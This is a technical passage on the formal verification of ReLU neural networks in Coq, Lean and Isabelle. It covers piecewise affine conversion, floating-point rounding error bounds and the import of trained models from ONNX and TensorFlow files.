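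M_f(M_g·x + b_g) + b_f = (M_f M_g)x + (M_f b_g + b_f).

Aleksandrov and Völlinger leave out the long Coq proof that composition preserves univalence, but the idea is simple. Suppose x lies in two of the polyhedra constructed for f ∘ g. The two corresponding pieces of g agree at x because g is univalent, so both map x to g(x). That point lies in both corresponding polyhedra of f, and the pieces of f agree there because f is univalent.

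A further theorem shows that composition is correct: if x is in the domain of g and g(x) is in the domain of f, then x is in the domain of the composed function, whose value at x is f(g(x)). Concatenation has a corresponding theorem.

### The example network in pieces

The conversion program, `transform_nn_to_pwaf`, recursively converts everything after the first layer and then composes the result with the first layer. It returns `None` if the network contains an `NNPlainLayer` or an `NNUnknownLayer`. A user who writes ReLU as an ordinary Coq function and puts it in an `NNPlainLayer` therefore can't convert the network, even though the function is still ReLU.

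For the example network, the recursion starts with W2, which is affine and needs one piece. Composing it with the ReLU layer gives four pieces in z1 and z2. Where z1 and z2 are both at least zero, the matrix is W2 = (−1, 2). Where z1 is at least zero and z2 is at most zero, the second entry becomes zero and the matrix is (−1, 0).

The last step pulls these pieces back through W1. The constraint −z2 ≤ 0 has c = (0, −1), and multiplying by W1 gives (1, −1), so the constraint becomes x1 − x2 ≤ 0. On the first quadrant, the matrix becomes (−1, 2)·W1 = (−4, 1). With the constraints simplified to inequalities between inputs, the result is:

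| z1 | z2 | Region of the plane | y | Part inside the input box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ x1 | x2 − 4·x1 | triangle (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ x1 | −2·x1 − x2 | triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ x1 | 2·x2 − 2·x1 | the point (0, 0) |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 2·x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ x1 | 0 | the point (0, 0) |

All four regions have full dimension on the plane. In the input box, however, neither input is negative, so 2·x1 + x2 is zero only at the origin. The last two regions therefore contain only that point in the box, and all four formulas give 0 there. The first two regions are triangles that meet along the diagonal. If x1 and x2 both equal t, the first formula gives t − 4t = −3t and the second gives −2t − t = −3t, so they agree on the diagonal, as univalence requires.

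An affine function on a triangle takes its maximum at a corner. The corner values are 0, 1 and −3 on the first triangle and 0, −2 and −3 on the second. The largest output on the whole box is therefore 1, at the input (0, 1), so the property y < 1.5 holds.

### What the correctness theorem leaves out

Let N be a network and f_N the function that the program builds from it. The theorem is that f_N(x) = N(x) for every x in the domain of f_N. Aleksandrov and Völlinger point out that this would hold trivially if the domain were empty, and that an additional proof is needed to show that f_N and N have the same domain.

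The gap matters because a missing piece can make a false property look true. If a faulty conversion dropped the first row of the table, the remaining pieces would still be univalent and would still agree with the network wherever they applied. One could then prove that y ≤ 0 at every point of the input box that lies in the function's domain. But the network returns 1 at (0, 1), which would no longer be in the domain.

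Nothing suggests that the actual program drops pieces, and the missing proof seems feasible. The composition theorem already guarantees that a composed function is defined wherever its parts are. Affine maps and ReLU are defined everywhere, so for networks made only of these, induction over the layers should show that f_N is too. A user can also prove this directly for a single small network. In the example, z1 and z2 are each either at most zero or at least zero, so the four regions cover the plane.

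It is less clear whether the group has since published the general proof. *A Formally Verified Neural Network Converter for the Interactive Theorem Prover Coq* (Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov, 2026) covers the earlier step of bringing a trained network into Coq, and its abstract mentions no theorem about domains. Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger then built a new system, *The Rocq-NN-Roll Prover*, which is listed in the *Accepted Papers* of the 2026 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). It targets hyperproperties, which relate a network's outputs on two or more inputs. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub, 2026) reports that the prover uses a formally verified elimination method to decide whether systems of linear inequalities have solutions. That description doesn't establish whether the prover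 includes the domain proof or avoids the need for it.

### The number of pieces

Each ReLU neuron has two pieces, and both operations combine every piece of one function with every piece of the other. A network with n ReLU neurons therefore has 2^n pieces, however the neurons are arranged in layers. For a very small network with 137 ReLU neurons, the list has about 1.7 × 10^41 entries, each with 137 constraints. Aleksandrov and Völlinger proved univalence for the operations in general, so a new network needs no new univalence proof, but no computer could store the list.

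Composition creates an entry for every pair of pieces, including pairs whose conditions no input can satisfy together, so most of the entries may be useless. For example, in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 137 neurons, each neuron changes sign along a line, and 137 lines divide a plane into at most 9,454 regions. Almost all of the 1.7 × 10^41 polyhedra that composition creates are therefore empty or have no area.

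Deleting empty polyhedra at the end would not avoid building them, because concatenation builds all the pieces of a layer before using the weights of the preceding affine map, and none of the pieces is empty at that stage. To build fewer, a program would have to add one neuron at a time and test after each step which regions still contain a point. Even that wouldn't help much with high-dimensional inputs. If 137 neurons take a 784-pixel image as input, every combination of signs can occur. Automated verifiers avoid listing every combination by splitting on a neuron's sign only when a query requires it.

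### Uses of the piecewise form

For small networks, the piecewise affine form reduces a property to a few problems in linear arithmetic. Coq's `lra` tactic, a decision procedure for linear real arithmetic, can solve each of them. On the first triangle, the assumptions include x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 1, and the goal is x2 − 4·x1 < 1.5. Adding the second assumption to −4 times the first gives x2 − 4·x1 ≤ 1, which implies the goal. On the second triangle, −2·x1 − x2 is never positive because neither input is negative. `lra` finds these combinations automatically, and Coq's kernel checks the resulting proofs. In 2023, Aleksandrov and Völlinger described `lra` as the starting point for automation they had not yet built.

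The newer prover handles the same problem with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which checks whether a bad output exists by removing one variable at a time. On the first triangle, a bad output means x2 − 4·x1 ≥ 1.5, or x2 ≥ 1.5 + 4·x1. Combining this with x2 ≤ 1 removes x2 and gives 1.5 + 4·x1 ≤ 1, so x1 ≤ −0.125. Combining that with x1 ≥ 0 removes x1 and leaves 0 ≤ −0.125, which is false, so there is no bad output on this triangle.

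Reading the maximum from the corners, as above, is harder to scale because a box with 784 inputs has 2^784 corners. Allamigeon and colleagues note that converting between inequalities and corners is widely seen as a main bottleneck in applications such as neural network verification. Their Coq checker confirms that a list of corners is complete, typically 1.5 to more than 5 times faster than a leading unverified C library can produce the list. The mathematical criterion behind the completeness test has only a pen-and-paper proof so far, so users have to trust it. Their definition of a polyhedron also comes from a different Coq library, so someone would have to connect it to the one in `PWAF`.

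The piecewise form also provides a standard for judging more compact descriptions of a network. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, treats a ReLU network as a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and gives exact encodings of it for two kinds of solver. SMT solvers decide logical combinations of constraints, while MILP solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A common MILP encoding gives each neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1. In the example, z2 lies between −1 and 1 on the input box, and four inequalities describe the second neuron:

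f2 ≥ 0, f2 ≥ z2, f2 ≤ a, f2 ≤ z2 + 1 − a.

If a = 1, the four inequalities force f2 = z2 and z2 ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force f2 = 0 and z2 ≤ 0. At z2 = 0, both values of a are allowed and give the same output, just as the two pieces of ReLU overlap and agree at 0. For n neurons, the encoding needs n such variables and 4n inequalities to describe all 2^n pieces. Proving the encoding correct requires showing that it allows exactly the same input-output pairs as the pieces.

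Many queries concern regions small enough to involve only a few pieces. Within the input box, the region of the local robustness query from the first section, around x̂ = (0, 1), lies inside the first triangle, so the formula y = x2 − 4·x1 is enough to decide the query. Aleksandrov and Völlinger's main candidate for further automation is a local search over polyhedra. The search could start from the piece that contains x̂ and move to neighbouring pieces only when the query region extends into them. The proof would have to show that the visited pieces cover the query region, which is a smaller version of the domain problem.

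## Real numbers, rationals and floating-point numbers as the network's arithmetic

The piecewise affine form of a ReLU network depends on laws of real arithmetic, such as those that let two affine maps be combined into one. Most deployed networks run in 32-bit floating point, where these laws hold only approximately. A theorem about the real-valued network can therefore be false for the deployed program.

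### How rounding changes a neuron's output

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 2^-23 (about 0.00000012) apart. After each operation, the machine rounds the exact result to the nearest available number. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, a rule called "ties to even".

Consider a neuron with three inputs, all equal to 1, weights 1, 2^-24 and 2^-24, and bias −1. Over the reals it outputs ReLU(2^-23), which is 2^-23. In floating point, the output depends on the order of addition:

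- **Left to right:** 1 + 2^-24 lies exactly halfway between 1 and 1 + 2^-23, so it rounds to 1. Adding the other 2^-24 gives 1 again. Subtracting 1 leaves 0, and the neuron outputs 0.
- **Small terms first:** 2^-24 + 2^-24 is exactly 2^-23, and 1 + 2^-23 needs no rounding. Subtracting 1 leaves 2^-23, and the neuron outputs a positive number.

The statement "this neuron's output is positive" is therefore a theorem over the reals but false for a floating-point program that adds from left to right. The two outputs differ only slightly, but multiplying them by a weight of 2^23 in the next layer would give 1 over the reals and 0 in the program.

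The order of addition does not affect the result of the example network, because each of its sums has only two nonzero terms and a + b always rounds to the same number as b + a. Rounding can still falsify a theorem about the network. Over the reals, y is below 1 at every point of the input box where x1 > 0. But at x1 = 2^-30 and x2 = 1, the exact values z1 = 1 + 2^-29 and z2 = 1 − 2^-30 both round to 1, so the program returns y = 2 − 1 = 1.

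Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that floating-point error matters for verification. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they searched for and found inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims.

### Choosing a type of number

Proofs are easiest over the real numbers, because addition is associative and the prover's libraries supply calculus and linear algebra. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and no program can decide in general whether one is positive, so nobody can run a network defined over the reals, even one that uses only ReLU. Real arithmetic also has no underflow, so transformer masks that rely on a tiny exponential rounding to zero leave a small positive weight instead.

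Rational numbers obey the same algebraic laws as the reals, and programs can compute with them. Every finite floating-point number is rational, and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, so a program can evaluate a trained ReLU network exactly. A sigmoid would need exponentials, which are usually irrational. Exact evaluation is useful in programs that check verifiers' certificates. But a theorem about rational arithmetic is no closer to the deployed program than one about real arithmetic, because both leave out the program's rounding.

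Rationals are also slow, since multiplying two fractions produces longer numerators and denominators. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares two ways of bounding how far a network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. For an image classifier, the calculation takes tens of hours in exact rationals and 19.5 seconds in 64-bit floating point with a proven allowance for rounding, although part of the speedup comes from multiplying smaller matrices.

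A user can also define a floating-point type inside the prover, as Bagnall and Stewart did in Coq. Theorems can then account for rounding, but they apply to a real machine only if the type rounds exactly as the machine does. The most faithful version is a bit-level model of the IEEE 754 standard, which specifies floating-point formats and how basic operations round.

### One graph with several arithmetics

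TorchLean's operator graphs take the number type as a parameter. The type must supply arithmetic, comparisons, constants and functions such as exp and tanh. It doesn't have to satisfy laws such as associativity, which floating-point numbers violate. A proof that reorders a sum therefore has to specify a number type for which reordering is valid.

| Number type | Can Lean run it? | Can the kernel reason about it? | Main use |
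|---|---|---|---|
| Reals | no | yes | reference theorems and derivatives |
| Intervals | yes | yes, for operators with proved rules | bounds over input regions |
| `FP32` and `NF` | no | yes | theorems about rounding error |
| `IEEE32Exec` | yes, slowly | yes | exact 32-bit behaviour |
| Lean's `Float` and `Float32` | yes, fast | no | ordinary execution |

Lean's built-in floating-point types are an exception because their operations are external compiled code with no definition in the logic. The kernel therefore cannot calculate even 1.0 + 1.0, and anyone who uses these types in a theorem about a network has to assume something about how they behave.

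George and colleagues replace them with `IEEE32Exec`, which defines 32-bit arithmetic in Lean itself, down to the individual bits. It includes the standard's special values: positive and negative zero, infinities, the very small "subnormal" numbers, and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0/0. On the three-input neuron, it would return 0 or 2^-23 depending on the order in which the definition adds the terms, as a conforming processor would.

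The IEEE 754 standard does not fully specify which bit pattern a NaN carries, so `IEEE32Exec` adopts one rule. The standard also does not require particular results for functions such as exp and tanh, which come from system libraries and can differ between platforms. TorchLean has its own deterministic versions of the functions that neural networks use most. For some others, such as trigonometric functions, it may call Lean's `Float` and round the result to 32 bits, in which case users must again trust the compiled code.

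### From bits to rounded real numbers

Bit-level definitions are awkward to use in proofs. To bound the error of a sum, one would have to follow carries and shifts through the digits. George and colleagues therefore have a second model, which follows the Coq library Flocq: perform each operation exactly in the reals, then round. `FP32` rounds to 32-bit precision, and `NF` allows other bases, precisions and rounding rules. Left to right, the neuron's calculation becomes

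Round(1 + 2^-24) = 1, Round(1 + 2^-24) = 1, Round(1 − 1) = 0.

Rounding is treated as a function on the reals, so the prover's theorems about inequalities apply to it. For each operator, a lemma bounds the output error in terms of the input errors. Induction over the graph then combines these lemmas into a bound for the whole network.

A refinement theorem connects the two models. Let toReal convert a finite 32-bit number into the real number it represents. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum,

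toReal(x ∘₃₂ y) = Round(toReal(x) ∘ toReal(y)),

where ∘₃₂ is the bit-level operation and ∘ the exact one (square root takes only one argument). The result extends to any expression built from these operations, so a user can run a network in `IEEE32Exec` and prove error bounds in `FP32`.

The theorem assumes that no NaN, infinity or overflow occurs, because no real number corresponds to NaN or infinity. For example, (2^127 + 2^127) − 2^127 equals 2^127 over the reals. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the first sum, 2^128, is too large for the format and becomes infinity, and subtracting 2^127 leaves infinity. Before using the theorem, one must prove that no input in the query region causes such an overflow. This is easy for the example network because no intermediate value exceeds 3 in absolute value.

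Both models and the theorem that connects them are defined within Lean. To extend the result to an actual processor, George and colleagues outline a further assumption called `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`. It states that the processor's addition and multiplication agree with the model whenever the results are finite, and that its ReLU always agrees. Any theorem about the deployed program then includes this assumption as a hypothesis.

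Both ways of evaluating the three-input neuron use correct 32-bit additions but give different outputs, so agreement on single operations is not enough. The assumption must also specify the order in which the machine adds, whether it fuses a multiplication and an addition into one rounded step, and whether it replaces subnormal numbers with zero. George and colleagues list these among the settings to record, but they leave the proof for any particular machine to future work.

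### The cost of the bit-level model

An experiment by George and colleagues shows how slow `IEEE32Exec` can be. The task was to train a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose decrease proves that the controlled system is stable. They timed the stage that looks for states violating the required conditions and adjusts the networks. They used the same starting weights in both systems, with a width of 100, ten candidate states and one step of projected gradient descent, which moves each candidate along a gradient and keeps it inside the allowed region.

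PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds under `IEEE32Exec`, roughly 80,000 times as long. Nine of the ten candidates had a positive loss in PyTorch, and seven did in TorchLean.

This compares two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate how much time the arithmetic takes. PyTorch's tensor code is also heavily optimised, and TorchLean doesn't try to match it. For the same reason, rounding may not explain the difference between nine and seven. Still, twenty minutes for a single step on ten points is too slow for training at any realistic scale. The bit-level model is better suited to checking a small network or a suspicious calculation, and ordinary floating point to everything else.

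### How far error bounds can close the gap

Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either of two solutions: verify the program that runs, or prove that guarantees about the idealised network extend to it. Error bounds are a way to do the latter without simulating any bits. The standard model of a rounded operation is

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a.

In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^-24 and a is 2^-150. The term η is zero for addition and subtraction, and matters only for products and quotients in the subnormal range.

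For any order of addition, the rounding error in a sum of n products w_j·x_j is at most γ_n·Σ|w_j·x_j|, plus a negligible contribution from η, where γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1 is roughly nu. In the three-input neuron, the sum of absolute values is about 1, so the weighted sum can be wrong by about 3u, and adding the bias can contribute another 2u of error. The exact result is only 2u, so the bound correctly does not guarantee a positive output.

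The same method works on the example network. Multiplying by 2 or −1 is exact. Rounding adds an error of at most 3u to z1 and at most u to z2, and ReLU adds none. The output layer doubles the error in z2, and its subtraction adds about 3u more. The total is 3u + 2u + 3u = 8u, or about 0.0000005. Since the exact y never exceeds 1, the computed y stays below 1.5 at every 32-bit input in the box.

Murray extends this to deep networks. If D_ℓ bounds the accumulated error after layer ℓ, then

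D_ℓ = α_ℓ·D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ, with D_0 = 0.

Here α_ℓ is the most that the layer can magnify an incoming error, and β_ℓ is the new error from its own rounding. Before each step, a separate condition on the weights and the size of the inputs rules out overflow. The result is a robustness test. Let m be the computed margin at an input x, meaning the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival, and let L limit how fast the exact margin can change. The network's prediction is the same at every 32-bit input within ε of x if, for every rival class,

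m − L·ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

The proof uses two error terms because it converts the computed margin at x to the exact margin, bounds the change in the exact margin between x and a nearby input, and then converts back to the computed margin at that input. The proof cannot use floating-point arithmetic throughout because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. No constant L therefore bounds changes in the computed margin as it does for the exact margin.

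Accounting for rounding reduces the share of test inputs that pass. For the last column, Murray also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measurements to tighten the error terms.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
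| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour images) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding error grows with the size of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 vectors are much longer relative to the perturbations that the test has to cover. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture. The extra terms cause no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic no input passes.

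Murray proved the theory in Coq, taking some standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. The Coq proof fixes one sequential order of addition, although the underlying mathematical bound holds for any order. Separate, unverified Python code produced these percentages.

How often rounding makes a real-valued theorem fail in practice depends on the network. Murray looked for errors in the answers of a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image networks, the search found wrong answers only for perturbations of about two millionths or less, and none among the test images at the usual perturbation sizes. After Murray altered the networks so that very large numbers cancelled, wrong answers appeared at the usual sizes too, while test accuracy hardly changed. A real-valued theorem is probably a good guide to an ordinary network with a comfortable margin.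 But the certifier's calculations were almost identical for the original and altered networks, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Rounding error can be as large as the exact result. In *When Can Depth Replace Precision?*, Soltanalian (2026) considers a network that starts at 0 and adds 1/D in each of D steps, rounding to a grid of spacing Δ each time. The exact result is 1. If D is greater than 2/Δ, each increment is less than half the grid spacing and is lost in rounding, so the state stays at 0. With a spacing of 0.01, this happens for any D above 200. Soltanalian checked this result in Lean. An error bound cannot correct the output, but changing the program to carry each rounded-off remainder over to the next step can.

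### When nobody knows the order of operations

Many verifiers handle rounding by computing with intervals and rounding the endpoints outwards. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. They show that outward rounding guarantees theoretical soundness, but guarantees practical soundness only if the verifier adds in the same order as the program, or in an order whose bounds happen to contain the program's extreme results.

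For example, if a verifier adds the three-input neuron's small terms first, every step is exact and its interval is the single point 2^-23. A machine that adds from left to right outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier adds from left to right, it gets the interval from 0 to 2^-22, which contains both possible outputs. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the terms in decreasing order, whether by value or by absolute value, does not always give the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is computationally intractable in general. On some hardware, the order of addition varies from run to run.

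One study tested eight verifiers on networks built to behave differently depending on the numerical precision or the order of addition. The same network could classify about 98% of digits correctly in one environment and almost none in another. Every verifier missed the change in behaviour in at least two of the networks. Because the networks were built to cause this failure, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary networks fail. It matters most to someone who receives a network from a source they do not trust.

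Szász and colleagues conclude that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. This may be too pessimistic about the order of addition. A verifier doesn't have to find the worst order if it uses a bound that covers every order, such as γ_n, though it then needs a wider margin. The precision and the treatment of subnormal numbers still have to be known.

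Another option is to verify the source code, where the order of operations is explicit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks written in C. According to Murray, its benchmark includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and existing program verifiers solve few of the instances. Compilers and processors can rearrange or fuse operations, so a proof about the source code also needs assumptions about them.

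On large systems, it may be more realistic to accept some variation and check that it stays small. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that accepts a network's result if each operator's output lies within a set tolerance, rather than requiring identical bits. The tolerances combine bounds derived from IEEE 754 with thresholds measured on previous runs. TorchLean's contracts for graphics-processor code also allow a stated tolerance. A proof could use the derived bounds directly, but it would have to assume the measured thresholds.

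## Importing trained models from TensorFlow, ONNX, PyTorch and JAX

A person can type the example network into a proof assistant, but a trained network may have millions of weights, so a program has to read them from a file. If the program reads a weight incorrectly, the kernel can't detect the error, because the resulting definition is still well formed.

### What an ONNX file contains

ONNX is the format that most automated verifiers read. Leaving out the zero biases and some metadata, an ONNX file for the example network would contain roughly this:

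```
ir_version 8        operator set version 13
input  x : float32, shape 2
output y : float32, shape 1
initializers:  W1 = rows (2, 1), (-1, 1)     W2 = row (-1, 2)
nodes:  z = MatMul(W1, x)
        f = Relu(z)
        y = MatMul(W2, f)
```

Each node in an ONNX graph applies a named operator to named values, and the initializers hold the weights. ONNX's *Intermediate Representation Specification* requires that the graph have no cycles and that each node come after the nodes whose outputs it uses.

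An ONNX operator's meaning depends on its version as well as its name. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. By default, versions before 13 treat everything after a tensor's first dimension as one list, while later versions, starting with 13, treat each slice along the last dimension as a separate list. On a tensor of shape 1 × 2 × 2 filled with zeros, the older Softmax returns 1/4 everywhere and the newer one returns 1/2. An importer that ignores the version will get one of them wrong. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) therefore identifies an ONNX operator by both its function and its version.

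A weight stored as an initializer is only a default value if it has the same name as one of the graph's inputs, and the software running the model may let a caller replace it. If the file above also listed W2 as an input, a caller could supply (−1, 3), and the output at (0, 1) would be 3 − 1 = 2. The property y < 1.5 would then hold for the default weights but not for every value of W2 the file allows. An importer has to rule out this case or treat W2 as a variable.

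An ONNX graph must declare how many dimensions each input has, but it can omit their sizes. If a definition uses those sizes in its types or side conditions, the importer has to get any missing ones from somewhere else. ONNX has a checker that detects many malformed models, but its *Security Assurance Case* warns that loading a file does not run the checker, so each tool has to call it explicitly.

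### How precisely ONNX defines its operators

ONNX's developers describe its semantics in English, with formulas for some operators. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* treats this as a mathematical semantics, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that ONNX still has no formal semantics. Anyone who imports an ONNX model into a proof assistant must therefore define every operator in the model and check by reading that each definition matches the documentation.

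Nobody has formalized the semantics of the whole ONNX format. It had 193 operators in mid-2025, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a verification tool that supports some of the operators in version 13. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) selects 21 operators, enough for nearly all the competition benchmarks with sequential networks. It leaves others out partly to include only operators whose semantics are understood well enough to avoid uncertainty in verification.

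The SONNX ("Safe ONNX") working group has been writing exact definitions for a subset of ONNX since 2024. Its members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes. The group wants a version of the format that engineers can use in systems that need safety certification. Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the group had not announced a release date, but some of the work is public.

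The repository *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers a subset of operators, including addition, matrix multiplication, convolution and sigmoid. Each has an informal description and two formal definitions in Why3, a verification platform that sends proof obligations to external solvers. The abstract definition is mathematical, and the concrete one is an imperative program that works on arrays as C stores them. The solvers prove that the program implements the abstract definition. For matrix multiplication, they prove that a loop with index arithmetic computes the right sums, a proof that can catch mistakes about rows and columns. Why3 then extracts C code from the concrete definition.

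A user of these definitions still has to trust the solvers and the extraction to C, since Why3 has no small kernel that rechecks the solvers' answers. Somebody also has to compare the abstract definition with ONNX's prose specification. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a second SONNX paper covers whole graphs, defining a non-deterministic execution semantics and proving that a deterministic implementation follows it. Critical Software, a member of the SONNX group, suggests that developers test faster implementations against the verified code.

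### Queries with ONNX as a parameter

The meaning of a verification query depends on the meaning of the network, and both need to be defined. The first version of VNN-LIB, the query language of the verification competition, had no formal semantics, and solvers implemented incompatible variants. Version 2.0 adds a formal semantics for queries, but ONNX still has none for networks.

Roy and colleagues achieve this by making the model format a parameter, which they call a network theory. A network theory has to supply number types, tensors, models and a way of referring to a node's output. It also has to supply a function ⟦·⟧ that maps each model to the mathematical function it computes. Everything in VNN-LIB is then defined in terms of these. After a line with the version number, the query for the example network is:

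```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))  (assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))  (assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

This query denotes a function from models to truth values. For a model m, the function returns true if some tensor X satisfies all five assertions when Y = ⟦m⟧(X). A verifier should answer UNSAT exactly when the function returns false. Roy and colleagues wrote the syntax, type system and semantics in Agda, which checks that they fit together.

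The first version left open whether the query was about the floating-point network, as it would be with `float32`, or about a function on the real numbers. By writing `real`, the author lets the verifier use the real-valued function and accepts that rounding may make the answer wrong for the deployed program.

VNN-LIB matches the query's inputs to the model's by order. The query doesn't mention a file or node names, so a user can re-export the model without changing the query. If a model has two inputs with the same type and shape and an exporter swaps them, the query still type-checks but refers to the wrong inputs.

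A network theory for a particular version of ONNX would need definitions of that version's operators, which SONNX has begun to write. Until such a theory exists, a proof about VNN-LIB 2.0 can show that a tool transforms queries correctly for any model format, but not what a given ONNX file computes.

### Isabelle's TensorFlow importer

Brucker and Stell avoid ONNX and read the format of TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. It splits a model into a JSON text file, which describes the layers and the training settings, and a binary file with the weights and biases. For the example network, the binary file would consist of nine 32-bit numbers, 36 bytes in all:

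2, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 2, 0

The JSON file lists names and shapes that show how to divide up the numbers: four for the first layer's weights, two for its biases, two for the second layer's weights and one for its bias. TensorFlow stores weights with one row per input and one column per neuron, so the first four numbers are W1 transposed. Isabelle's list model has one row per neuron, so some program has to transpose the matrix during import. Without that step, the second layer's sizes would not match and Isabelle's well-formedness condition would fail, but a network whose weight matrices were all square would still pass. W1 is square, and transposing only W1 gives the faulty network from earlier, with y = 2 at (0, 1).

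A user imports a model with one line, such as `import_TensorFlow compass file model.json as json`. The command works as follows:

1. A parser reads the JSON file.
2. A function called `transform_json` decodes the binary file and inserts its numbers into the JSON data at the places given by the list of shapes.
3. An encoder turns the result into an Isabelle definition. The default encoder reproduces the JSON structure, including the training settings. Developers can register others, and a function called `convert_layers` extracts a plain sequence of layers for them.

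All of this code is written in ML, Isabelle's implementation language, and runs outside the logic. No theorem connects the file to the definition, so users have to trust the code. The code is fairly simple, since it recognises only input, dense and output layers and 18 activation functions. Brucker and Stell matched the activations to the names in TensorFlow 2.8.0. If a later version changed the formula behind a name, the importer would still use the old one.

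A model's weights can change slightly on import. In the documentation's compass example, the imported definition contains one weight twice. The training settings list it as 0.04108836501836777, which matches a 32-bit number in every digit, but the weight itself appears as 0.041088365, which is too small by about 2 × 10^-11. The theorem is therefore about a network very close but not identical to the trained one. The difference is far smaller than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size, so any property proved with a reasonable margin also holds for the trained network. A proof about exact floating-point outputs would need the exact weights.

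After the import, users should also check the `nn_proof_mode` setting, which determines how the package's automatic proofs run. In `safe` mode, Isabelle simplifies terms step by step through the kernel. The `nbe` mode (the default) and the `eval` mode instead run compiled code, and Isabelle accepts the result, much as Lean does with `native_decide`. A fourth mode, `sorry`, accepts statements without proof.

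### A verified converter from ONNX to Coq

Gummersbach and colleagues replaced trusted import code with a verified ONNX-to-Coq converter, presented at a 2025 symposium. They describe it as the first formally verified neural network converter for a theorem prover. They built it because verification results apply only to the converted network, so an error in the conversion undermines all of them.

To verify a converter, one needs four things in the prover's logic: a data type for ONNX models, a function that evaluates them, the type of networks to convert to, and the converter itself. A correctness theorem for such a program has the general form

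if convert(m) = Some N, then eval_ONNX(m, x) = eval(N, x) for every input x,

where m is the ONNX model and N is the converted network. One proof covers every model that the converter accepts, so importing another model requires no new proof. For the example network, the theorem would exclude a transposed W1, because the two sides would then differ at (0, 1).

The theorem covers only models that the converter accepts, so a converter that rejected every model would satisfy it too. A verified converter's usefulness therefore depends as much on which operators it supports as on its theorem. The target type also limits which models can be imported. For example, a model with a residual connection doesn't fit directly into the `NNSequential` type that two members of the group had defined earlier.

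The left side of the equation is a weak point for any such converter. ONNX has no official formal semantics, so the people who verify the converter have to write eval_ONNX themselves. The `Gemm` operator, which multiplies matrices and adds a bias, has a setting, `transB`, that determines whether to transpose the second matrix. If both eval_ONNX and the converter ignored `transB`, the two sides would still agree and the theorem would be true, but the imported network would be wrong whenever a file used the setting.

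An ONNX file is encoded in a binary format called Protocol Buffers, and a program has to decode it into the data type that the theorem is about. Unless the proof covers this decoding, users must trust that it is correct. Gummersbach and colleagues fairly describe their converter as narrowing the gap between the environment in which a network runs and the one in which people verify it.

### Importing into TorchLean

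TorchLean uses Python to read files. For problems in the style of the verification competition, a Python step converts the ONNX network and the VNN-LIB query to JSON, and Lean builds its operator graph from the JSON. Lean can then check that the graph is well typed and prove theorems about its denotation. Like the ML code in Isabelle, the Python step is outside the proof.

George and colleagues describe outside programs such as Python and PyTorch as producing output that Lean has to check. This works well for some kinds of output, such as a verifier's bounds on a network's outputs, which Lean can test against the graph and reject if they are wrong. Lean can't check the network itself this way, because it has no second description of the network to compare it with. It would detect a missing weight, but not two weights in the wrong order.

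There is less to trust if the user writes the architecture in TorchLean and imports only the parameters from PyTorch. The operators don't pass through an exporter, so their versions and default settings don't matter. The import still relies on the parameters ending up in the right places and on the user's claim that the TorchLean program has the same structure as the PyTorch one.

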